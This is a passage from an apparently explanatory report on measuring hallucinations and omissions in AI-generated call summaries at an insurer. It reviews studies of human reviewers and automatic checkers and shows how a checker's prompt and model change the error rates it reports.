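Better evidence will take time. *Beyond Time Saved*, which proposes a framework for evaluating AI documentation, notes that formal studies take several years and that long-term groups of patients and users have not yet been followed for long enough. Results from separate studies also cannot be combined to show a trend. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two tested their systems on data from other institutions or populations. Because the studies differ so much, a lower rate in a later year could reflect an easier task or a narrower definition of an error. To know whether its own summaries are getting worse, an insurer has to measure them itself, using the same definition each time.

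## Why summaries stay fluent when they go wrong

An insurer might hope to avoid the cost of regular checks against recordings, since staff or customers would surely notice if the summaries got worse. The argument that they might not notice has three premises:

1. A language model's fluency comes from its general training and does not depend on whether it has understood a particular call.
2. Readers take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy.
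3. Most people who read a summary later have not heard the call.

If all three are true, the defect rate can rise while the summaries stay readable and edits and complaints stay at their usual level. This also depends on how many errors the handler who took the call misses, which the argument does not account for.

### From a garbled passage to a plausible sentence

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating how probable each possible next token is from the transcript, the summary so far and patterns it learned from an enormous amount of other text. Its grammar, its tone and the format of a call note come mostly from those patterns, but the facts have to come from the transcript. Where the transcript is garbled, the model fills in details that the patterns make probable, and the resulting sentence is as fluent as the others.

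Suppose Ruth Hale rings a third time to say her roofer thinks "the flaunching has gone" on her chimney. Flaunching is the mortar that holds a chimney pot in place. The recogniser transcribes this uncommon word as "launching", which makes no sense in a call about a roof. The language model then writes "Chimney flashing has failed" in the summary. Flashing, the metal strip that seals the joint between a chimney and a roof, is a much more common word. The sentence is clear and plausible, but it sends the insurer to the wrong repair while a chimney pot is loose.

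Changing "launching" to "flashing" is a reasonable guess. Suppose callers mention flashing 50 times as often as flaunching, but the recogniser is 10 times as likely to mishear "flaunching" as "launching" as it is to mishear "flashing" that way. When "launching" appears in a transcript, the caller is then five times as likely to have said "flashing" (50 ÷ 10), so the guess is right five times out of six. A language model's training favours common words in a similar way, though the model does not carry out this exact calculation. This is also how it can correct "tights" to "tiles". The guesses fail on uncommon details, such as rare terms, unusual surnames and the names of new policies. A new product can therefore raise the defect rate while the summaries remain fluent.

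Errors reported in published studies are often plausible. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used both video and sound got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories. It recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergies, a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, and a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. A reader with only the record would have little reason to question any of these. The cause of these errors is unclear from the examples, and the scribe may have misread a label.

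Two studies give more direct evidence that a summary can be fluent but inaccurate. In the meetings study by Cornell and colleagues, even very poor transcripts hardly affected the fluency scores. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or one of five language models had written them. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries for informativeness and faithfulness, but two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries for coherence. None of the material came from telephone calls, but the results support the first premise.

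### What readers notice

There is less evidence that fluency itself misleads readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded people's brain activity and suggests that fluent hallucinations may not trigger the mental processes involved in checking facts. This interpretation of the brain signals is tentative and does not show how many errors people missed.

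The argument needs only the weaker premise that people often accept a wrong output when nothing marks it as wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the check. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

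The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed (79%). Beginner programmers fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The 39% figure is not an estimate for call handlers, because success varied from 8% to 75% across tasks and code differs from prose. Programmers can test code by running it, which handlers can't do with a summary, though a 120-word summary is easier to read than a program. The mismatch between confidence and success matters more for an insurer, because it means handlers' assurances about the summaries may be unreliable.

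A wrong suggestion can mislead experts even without fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. Alongside each mammogram they saw only a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI system. When that category was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

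As for the third premise, many later readers, as at ACC, have not heard the call and cannot access the recording. They can notice a conflict with other evidence, for example if a roofer's invoice lists fifteen tiles and Hale's file lists fifty. But the invoice may arrive weeks later, and many details, such as a promise to ring back, never appear in another document.

### What the handler can catch

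The handler has heard the call and can correct the draft before anyone relies on it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research on notes made by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false details, but the least experienced left them in. At an insurer, the least experienced handlers may be the temporary staff who answer calls after a storm.

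Staff also tend to reject the worst drafts if they have the choice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automatic check to count errors in 1,570 drafts of replies to patients. The drafts that staff used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. A few subtle omissions, such as failing to refer a patient for more urgent care, were more common in the drafts they used, but the largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or only one or two of the 132 drafts used.

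A reviewer who knows the source first-hand can still miss an error. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience watched and scored 12 teaching videos, then rated how much they agreed with an AI system's scores for the same videos. The researchers had altered some of the system's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these alterations were suitable for analysis. The experts knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. Given one planted score and one correct score picked at random, they would give the planted one the lower agreement rating about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

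The wording of a draft can also influence the person correcting it. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers, and most kept some of the subtle errors. One participant added an action that the draft had left out, but still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did. On Tuesday, Hale's handler similarly corrected the name of her street but left the fifty tiles unchanged.

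Even a little extra work can discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Participants who had to type the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. An insurer that made handlers type a reason for every change could therefore end up with more errors in its files.

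These experiments don't show how often handlers catch errors. Even in medicine, according to *From authoring to editing*, studies of deployed scribes have concentrated on time and workload and have not measured whether doctors catch the errors. An insurer would have to measure this itself by comparing both the drafts and the approved summaries with the recordings.

### Failures that show

Some failures, such as the stray phrase in NatWest's pilot summaries, are visible without a recording. Monitoring the length, layout and themes of summaries, as NatWest does, takes few resources and covers every summary, but it can detect only errors that change the form of the text.

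| Problem in the summaries | Would monitoring of form detect it? |
|---|---|
| A required heading disappears | Yes, as a missing theme |
| Wording becomes vague | Often, through fewer names, dates and sums |
| Summaries of long calls stop halfway | Probably, through length and missing themes |
| "Flashing" replaces "flaunching" | No |
| "Fifty tiles" replaces "fifteen tiles" | No |
| "Will visit" replaces "might visit" | No |
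| A refusal of consent is missing | Only if the insurer counts refusals separately |

Switching to a new language model may not noticeably change the style of the summaries. Liu and colleagues found similar habits in all five models they tested, including less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than in human summaries. An insurer should investigate a sudden change in form, but stable form isn't evidence that the summaries are still accurate.

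A visible failure can also make people check more carefully, though perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the task. If handlers behave similarly, seeing an obviously absurd summary will do little to help them catch plausible errors later the same day.

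### Whether newer models solve the problem

Better models make fewer errors on some tasks, and the medical scribe Hyperscribe scored higher with newer models. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written each one. They rated the model's summaries as similarly correct and more concise, but less complete. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both, so it did not show the difference in completeness. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

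More recent studies still find many errors. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, raters ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. *One note in three* examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations. After two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, 24.8% of the notes still had at least one. That figure leaves out invented identities and dates, which the scribes might have avoided with access to patients' records. Under other standards, the share ranged from 28% to 97%, so an insurer can't compare it directly with its own defect rate.

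None of this shows whether a particular call summariser is getting better or worse. A lower error rate reduces the harm, but it can also make errors harder to notice because handlers meet them less often. A handler who takes 30 calls a day will see about one defective summary a day at a defect rate of 3.5%, but fewer than one a week at 0.5%. In interviews that preceded the programming experiment, one participant said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The experiment by Beck and colleagues provides some evidence against this effect, because it made no meaningful difference whether the AI system's first three tables were all correct or all contained errors. But three tables give people much less experience of a system than months of good summaries do.

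### What edits measure

NatWest began tracking edits during its pilot because advisers couldn't consistently give feedback on each summary. Gupta and colleagues sorted edits from more than 300 summaries into four levels.

| Level of editing | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Minor: grammar, or added context with the key points unchanged | 8.5% |
| Moderate: fewer than five words corrected | 1.5% |
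| Major: sentences with key information rewritten | 1% |

An unedited summary may mean that the adviser checked it and found nothing worth changing, or that nobody checked it properly. The 89% includes both kinds, and the paper does not estimate how many were of each. The 1% is only about three summaries. If advisers corrected every major error, about 1% of drafts had one, but if they corrected only one in ten, about 10% did.

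An edit's size is also a poor measure of its importance. Changing "fifty" to "fifteen" alters one word, so it would probably count as moderate. Adding the refusal of consent to the summary of Hale's second call might count as minor, because the existing points would not change.

Editing habits differ between people and professions. At the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited, compared with 89% at NatWest. The average share of words each doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect quality score to all 26 notes they assessed, but in the notes with editing data they typically changed about a third of the words. Many of those changes were presumably stylistic. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, 41% corrected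 nearly all of their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

Summaries that need less editing can still contain more invented statements. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors edited both human-written and AI-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. The AI's summaries needed less editing, and senior doctors found them at least as complete, concise and cohesive as the human-written ones. But they thought that, even after editing, the AI's summaries contained more invented statements, though usually not severe ones. The editors had only three minutes for each summary, which is more than many call handlers would have.

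The number of corrections depends on both the drafts and the people checking them:

corrections = drafts with a serious error × share of those drafts that handlers correct

This table applies the formula to Hale's insurer in three weeks of 10,000 calls, with invented figures.

| Week | Drafts with a serious error | Share corrected | Corrections | Defective summaries filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 30% | 150 | 350 (3.5%) |
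| Worse drafts, less careful handlers | 750 | 20% | 150 | 600 (6%) |
| Same drafts, more careful handlers | 500 | 60% | 300 | 200 (2%) |

In the second week, the number of corrections is normal, but the defect rate has risen by more than two-thirds. In the third week, customers' files are better than usual, even though corrections have doubled, which could look like a fault in the model.

The insurer can narrow down the possibilities by logging how long each draft is open before the handler approves it. Nobody can read 120 words in three seconds, so a rise in such approvals would suggest that fewer people are checking. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time went on the repair itself. A long review is weaker evidence than a very short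 one, because the handler may have left the draft open while doing something else. To find out whether unedited summaries are right, the insurer has to compare a random sample of them with the recordings.

### Comments and complaints

Voluntary comments can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed comments that UCSF doctors submitted through an AI scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025. They excluded 77 comments that did not concern safety and grouped the other 390. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication, including misspelt names, wrong doses and unclear instructions. Another 59 concerned poor records of discussions, such as the risks and benefits of surgery, and 37 concerned remarks attributed to the wrong person or confusion about who was present.

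These comments are much less useful for estimating how often errors occur. The doctors used the scribe for 50,123 patient visits but commented on fewer than 1% of them, and 415 of the 470 doctors never commented. One doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, so without that doctor the total would have been about a third lower, even with no change in the notes. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come largely from a single specialist, so it does not show that the scribe was especially bad at that specialty.

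Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it. Others may not notice the error, or may decide that reporting it is not worth the time. The undercount could be large. When doctors at UC Davis answered questions about particular notes, they found errors in about 32% of the notes, roughly forty times the rate of safety-related comments at UCSF. The two hospitals' notes may have differed in quality, but doctors will usually report more errors when asked directly about a particular note than when given an optional comment box.

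Users can also be satisfied with a tool that makes frequent errors. At NatWest, 22 advisers rated more than 150 summaries for precision, completeness and clarity, and gave 85% of them the highest rating. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a tool for writing rehabilitation discharge summaries. Users found it easy to use, and it cut the median writing time from 23 minutes to 10, but nine of the 11 summaries in a safety sample had at least one error that a therapist needed to check. That sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows why an insurer should not substitute a satisfaction survey for an accuracy check.

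Customer complaints are an even less complete measure, because most customers never see the summary. An error shows up in this measure only if it causes a problem the customer notices, the customer complains, and somebody traces the problem to the summary. Suppose that 10% of the insurer's 350 defective summaries in an ordinary week cause a noticeable problem, 20% of those customers complain, and staff trace half of the complaints to the summary. The insurer would then trace an average of 3.5 complaints a week. If the defect rate rose by half, the average would be about 5.3. But about a quarter of ordinary weeks would have five or more by chance, so the insurer could infer almost nothing from one week with five. Complaints might also arrive months after the calls, when the insurer has deleted the recordings.

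## Automatic checks of a summary against its source

Listening to every call in an ordinary week would take the invented insurer about 3,300 hours of staff time. An automatic checker, a program that compares a summary with its source and flags suspected errors, can cover every call. The source is nearly always the transcript, so the checker will usually miss transcription errors, such as the "fifty tiles" in the summary of Ruth Hale's first call.

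### The four steps

Most recent checkers work through a summary in the same order:

1. Split the summary into statements. "The visit is now on Monday, and a roofer has stopped the leak" becomes two statements, each of which makes sense alone.
2. Find the relevant passages in the transcript. For the roofer, a search by meaning should find Hale's remark that rain still gets in at one corner.
3. Compare each statement with its passages and mark it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
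4. Combine the results into a ratio, such as three supported statements out of five, or into one verdict on the whole summary.

Splitting a summary into statements seems to cause few errors. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model split 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million statements. Three other models voted on whether each statement followed from its summary and rejected 0.22% of them.

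Searching the transcript is riskier than giving the checker all of it, because a search may find Hale's request to cancel her claim but miss that she withdrew the request three minutes later. A twelve-minute call is short enough to include in full.

A small error rate on individual statements can become a large one when the results are combined for a whole summary. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct statements, and its mistakes are independent, about 18% of flawless ten-statement summaries will get at least one false flag (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). An insurer that treats every flag as a defect will therefore get a much higher defect rate than one that counts only serious errors.

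### Ways to compare a statement with a call

Older measures counted the words that a summary shared with one written by a person, without checking its statements. NatWest compared its summaries with 200 notes that advisers had typed after past conversations, and scored 0.44 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, one such measure. Changing "fifteen" to "fifty" would barely affect the score. Human notes are also poor references. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used language models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average per note was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

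Four methods compare the summary with the call. The simplest extracts names, dates and sums of money from the summary and looks for them in the transcript. It takes little computation and catches invented amounts, but it ignores how the details are related. For example, "The assessor will ring by five" passes if the call mentions an assessor and five o'clock, even if it was the handler who promised to ring.

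An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. Developers train it on pairs of short texts that people have labelled according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It can detect that "rain still gets in" conflicts with "a roofer has stopped the leak". Dialogue is harder because the meaning is often spread over several turns. For example, "No, I don't" can't be interpreted without the handler's question.

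Question-answering checks turn the summary into questions, such as "When is the visit?", and compare the answers from the summary with those from the transcript. *QAFactEval*, from 2022, is a well-known example. The method is good at finding a wrong date or person, but it depends on which questions the program generates. For example, "When is the visit?" has the same answer in "The assessor might visit on Friday" and "The assessor will visit on Friday", so it would miss the change in certainty.

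A language-model judge receives the transcript, the summary and written instructions, and can use the whole conversation. In *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025), for example, the model rates each point in a dialogue summary from 0 to 5. A point scores 0 if it is absent from the dialogue or seriously misleading, so a 0 does not show whether the point was invented or distorted.

The table below shows what each method should catch when it compares Hale's summaries with the transcripts. The entries follow from how the methods work and are not measurements.

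| Error in the summary | Names and numbers | Entailment model | Question answering | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel costs £59, not £95 | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| "A roofer has stopped the leak" | No | Usually, with the right passage | If it asks about the leak | Usually |
| "The assessor will ring by five" | No | Sometimes | If it asks who will ring | Usually |
| Request to cancel, without its withdrawal | No | Rarely | Sometimes | If it considers the whole call |
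| "Fifty tiles", as in the transcript | No | No | No | No |
| Refusal of consent missing | No | No | No | Unreliably |

A judge also needs instructions that suit conversations. Ramnath and colleagues point out that two earlier sets of error types for dialogue summaries, including the one in *FineSurE*, have no category for errors about speakers and turns. A judge that follows either set is not instructed to check whether the summary attributes the handler's remarks to Hale.

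Judge models can also favour text they generated themselves. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by excluding each model's ratings of its own summaries. If Hale's insurer switched its call summariser to the same model as its checker, the scores might rise even if the summaries were no better.

### DreamCatcher at NatWest

NatWest's checker, DreamCatcher, combines several of these methods in four layers, which Gupta and colleagues describe in the AUTOSUMM paper.

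| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | Extracts 18 types of detail, such as people, dates and sums of money, and looks for them in the transcript |
| Semantic | For sentences with a mismatch, finds the transcript passages closest in meaning |
| Entailment | Uses a model called BART MNLI to estimate whether the summary follows from the transcript |
| Scoring | Combines the semantic and entailment scores into a measure of hallucination |

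The syntactic layer allows near matches for names but not for numbers, so "Hail" can match "Hale" but £59 cannot match £95. Suppose a summary gives £190 as the cost of Joan Hale's hotel, but the call mentions only two nights at £95. The syntactic layer finds no £190 in the transcript and passes the sentence to the later layers, which have to recognise that the total follows from the call.

This order saves computing because only sentences with a mismatch need the slower checks, but it can miss errors in other sentences. "A roofer has stopped the leak" contains no name or number, and the day in "Assessor will visit on Friday" is in the transcript. Neither sentence has a mismatch to send it to the semantic layer, so a checker built exactly as the paper describes would probably pass both. DreamCatcher looks only for hallucinations, not omissions.

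Gupta and colleagues tested DreamCatcher on 76 cases labelled by people. The program's results matched the labels in 75 cases, 69 without a hallucination and 6 with one. The layout of the results leaves unclear whether the program missed a hallucination or raised a false alarm in the remaining case, so it caught either 6 of 7 hallucinations or all 6.

The test shows that DreamCatcher can tell hallucinated cases like these from sound ones, since random flags would almost never match the labels so well. But it estimates sensitivity, the share of hallucinated cases that the program catches, only imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval is 54% to 100% for 6 out of 6, and 42% to almost 100% for 6 out of 7. A checker that misses one hallucinated case in four would still catch all of a random six about 18% of the time (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18).

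The estimate of the false-alarm rate is more precise but still rough. No false alarms in 69 sound summaries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and one in 70 with a rate of up to about 8%. At Hale's insurer, with 9,650 sound summaries in an ordinary week, those upper limits would mean about 500 or 740 false flags a week. Six or seven hallucinations are also too few to compare how well the program detects invented sums, wrong speakers and changed meanings.

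To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, the insurer would need about 140 defective summaries. At a defect rate of 3.5%, its staff would have to check about 4,000 randomly chosen summaries to find that many. Planting errors in sound summaries is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

### Omissions need a second pass

The four steps, like replay by timestamp, start from the summary, so they cannot find omissions. To find them, a checker has to list the important facts in the call and look for each one in the summary.

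Simply asking a language model whether anything is missing works badly. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, with one note in each pair intact and the other containing a single error, either a missing fact or added or altered content. They tested eight versions of a judge based on one GPT model and measured how often each gave the flawed note the lower score, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The rates were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

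In practice a judge has no intact copy of the note for comparison. When the instructions mentioned completeness and asked for a yes-or-no verdict, the judges flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the intact ones. Repeating the question eight times, rewording it and letting a program search for better wording all failed to produce a usable check. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission, unlike an invented statement, gives the model no text to examine.

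Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Intact notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate stages: list the facts, review the list, check each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that lists and checks, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

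The staged method identifies the missing fact and rates its importance, which would help a reviewer. The single prompt gives only a score, but it costs less and catches more omissions. It still misses nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note. This may matter less for a 120-word call summary, which has little room for repetition.

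The eight judges had to answer without a reasoning stage, as a company might require to save time and money. Some models do better than others. One judge design based on a Gemini model caught about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%, although that model also had some reasoning time. Fox and his three co-authors have a commercial interest because they work for a company that sells evaluation tools, but they have released the test notes and prompts. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) also starts from the source to look for omissions.

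The fact list has to be selective. A simple version that extracted about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the intact notes, because no normal note includes every fact. Choosing the important facts seems to be especially hard in customer service. Zhou and colleagues had a model propose key facts, then asked people to judge those that the model rejected on a second look. The people agreed least on customer service conversations, at 0.45 where 1 is full agreement, and most on healthcare, at 0.67. Hale's insurer could write a separate list for each type of call, and always include promises, consent, payments and safety risks.

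### How accurate current checkers are

The best recent figures for dialogue come from Zhou and colleagues. Their 1,800 conversations include customer service, medical consultations and meetings, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Graduate students checked 2,625 statements from 120 summaries against the conversations, and seven language models then judged the same statements. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported statements caught and the share of supported statements passed, ranged from 75% to 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

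The models did better at finding key facts in the summaries, scoring between 0.93 and 0.96 on macro F1, another measure with a maximum of 1. These scores do not conflict with the poor results of Fox and colleagues, because the models here were given a finished list of facts and did not have to do the harder task of working out what the summary should contain.

These figures may not hold for telephone calls. The customer service conversations average 266 tokens, or about 200 words, compared with about 1,100 words for a typical short call at NatWest. The seven models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

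Medical studies report higher agreement, but mostly for written records. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues (2025) tested language-model judges on summaries of patients' records, using a standard form to score nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. The median score difference was zero. The model took 22 seconds per summary and the clinicians about 10 minutes. Adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o and some other models less accurate.

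That result supports using a model to rate summaries in bulk. It does not show how often the model would catch one wrong date, because a single error may hardly affect nine ratings of quality. Chung and colleagues, cited in *One note in three*, came closer to testing this. Their checker had access to the patient's record and agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. But percentage agreement can make a checker look better than it is. If 90% of statements were supported, a program that passed every statement would score 90%.

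A score can also be too high to be useful. In a Stanford test of call-centre summaries, eight models each summarised 240 transcripts, and all eight scored between 0.999 and 1 for faithfulness. They included the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which would normally differ in quality. Either the task was too easy to separate the models, or the scoring failed to detect the differences. In either case, an insurer tracking this score would have almost no chance of seeing an improvement and might not see a decline.

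### The audit of three AI scribes

*One note in three* is the most detailed study of how a checker's design affects the errors it reports. The same four researchers who studied omissions ran 142 medical consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and collected 565 notes. Fifty-seven were recorded British consultations with actors, 45 were simulated American ones, and the team wrote the other 40, most of which included details that scribes tend to mishandle.

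The audit first searched widely for possible errors and then tried to dismiss them:

1. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, went through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one known kind of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model's ratings of importance reduced these to 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate, using the full note and transcript. They both rejected 4,663 and both upheld 423.
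4. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, decided the 812 cases on which they disagreed. It upheld 195, which brought the total to 618.

The 618 surviving findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0–35.6%). Several passes could find the same error, so the study estimates that there were about 265 distinct errors. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, and in one of those calls the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. In another consultation, which resembles Hale's request to cancel her claim, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

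The models upheld some kinds of error much more often than others.

| Kind of error | Candidates upheld | Similar error at Hale's insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 32.2% | Hotel costs £59 instead of £95 |
| Invented content | 24.6% | "Customer was satisfied with the outcome" |
| Wrong person or source | 20.7% | "The assessor will ring by five" |
| Omission | 6.1% | No mention of the refusal of consent |
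| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 4.5% | "Assessor will visit on Friday" |

A model can check a disputed number against the transcript, but it has to judge whether a note should have included a fact. Because its instructions were to reject anything uncertain, the low figures for omissions and overstated plans do not show that these errors were rare.

Two clinicians reviewed samples of the findings. One, a physician and co-author, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated as important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were shown, but the results don't show which.

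### The effect of one instruction

The audit then tested the strictness of its review on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. Claude Opus 5 had already reviewed these candidates with instructions to refute each one "if at all defensible" and to reject it when in doubt. It reviewed them again with the same evidence and settings, but with instructions to uphold any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable.

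| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction alone raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. The model changed its verdict on 902 candidates, always from rejected to upheld. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction had a smaller effect on the candidates but doubled the share of notes found to have an error. Adding the second model and the tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 barely changed the totals.

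The lenient figure of 97% includes trivial faults, and the strict figure of 28% omits errors that clinicians considered real, so neither is the true error rate. Both also depend on which candidates the first search proposed.

Other researchers have also found that error rates depend heavily on how notes are checked. When Vachhani and colleagues, cited in *One note in three*, counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported, the share of flagged content in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. In a study by Bergman and colleagues, an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. Both teams work for companies that make documentation software, but the differences within each study are still informative.

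Small differences in a prompt's wording could also change how a model scores reasonable inferences in a summary. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies reworded versions of one prompt for rating summaries of conversations. One version gives the top score when all facts "align with" the source, and another requires the source to entail every statement.

### Keeping the checker fixed

A trend in a checker's results is reliable evidence of a change in the summaries only if the checker, its prompt and its standard stay the same. Suppose the supplier of the model that Hale's insurer uses to check summaries retires it in March, and the team switches to another company's model but keeps the prompt. If the effect were as large as in the audit, the share of flagged summaries could jump from 28% to 55% even though the summaries had not changed. The insurer might then withdraw a call summariser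 that was working as well as before. A more lenient checker could hide a real decline.

A new standard affects each kind of error differently, so the insurer cannot correct the chart by multiplying the old results by a constant. In the audit, the lenient instruction raised the share of upheld candidates for text under the wrong heading from 4.3% to 88.5%. It also reduced the gap between the best and worst scribes from 4.5 times to 1.2 times, and reversed the ranking of two scribes. A comparison between an old and a new call summariser can therefore also depend on the standard.

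Zhou and colleagues found more stable results when they replaced their checking model with two others. All three models ranked 28 summarisers in a similar order. This helps with choosing a summariser, but an insurer that tracks one system over time needs the scores themselves to stay comparable.

The insurer should record and hold constant:

- the exact version and settings of the checking model
- every word of the prompt, including any examples
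- the rules for splitting a summary and selecting passages
- the list of important facts for each type of call
- the definition of a serious error, and the score or number of votes that triggers a flag

Even a fixed checker's verdicts vary from one run to the next. The eight judges in the study of omissions gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. *One note in three* ran its full audit only once, so it provides no estimate of this variation. The insurer can measure it by checking the same few hundred summaries several times before it starts a chart. Repeating that test regularly would also help reveal unannounced changes the supplier makes to the checking model.

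Some changes to the checker are unavoidable. If the insurer starts requiring roof inspections, for example, the checker's list of important facts for storm claims has to include them. The insurer should then run the old and new checkers on the same stored summaries, draw a break in the chart on the date of the change, and use the new checker to recalculate earlier weeks for which it still has transcripts. With a 90-day limit on keeping transcripts, that would cover only about the last three months.

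Cost also affects which checks the insurer can keep running. The searches and reviews in *One note in three* cost about $530 in model calls, or 94 cents per note. At that rate, checking 10,000 calls a week would cost about $9,400. Zhou and colleagues spent about $2,300 on both writing and checking 50,400 summaries, or less than five cents each. The insurer could run a cheap checker on every summary and a more thorough one on a random sample, but it should chart the two sets of results separately. Each chart would need to be corrected for its checker's errors to give the defect rate.

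## Estimating the defect rate when the checker makes mistakes

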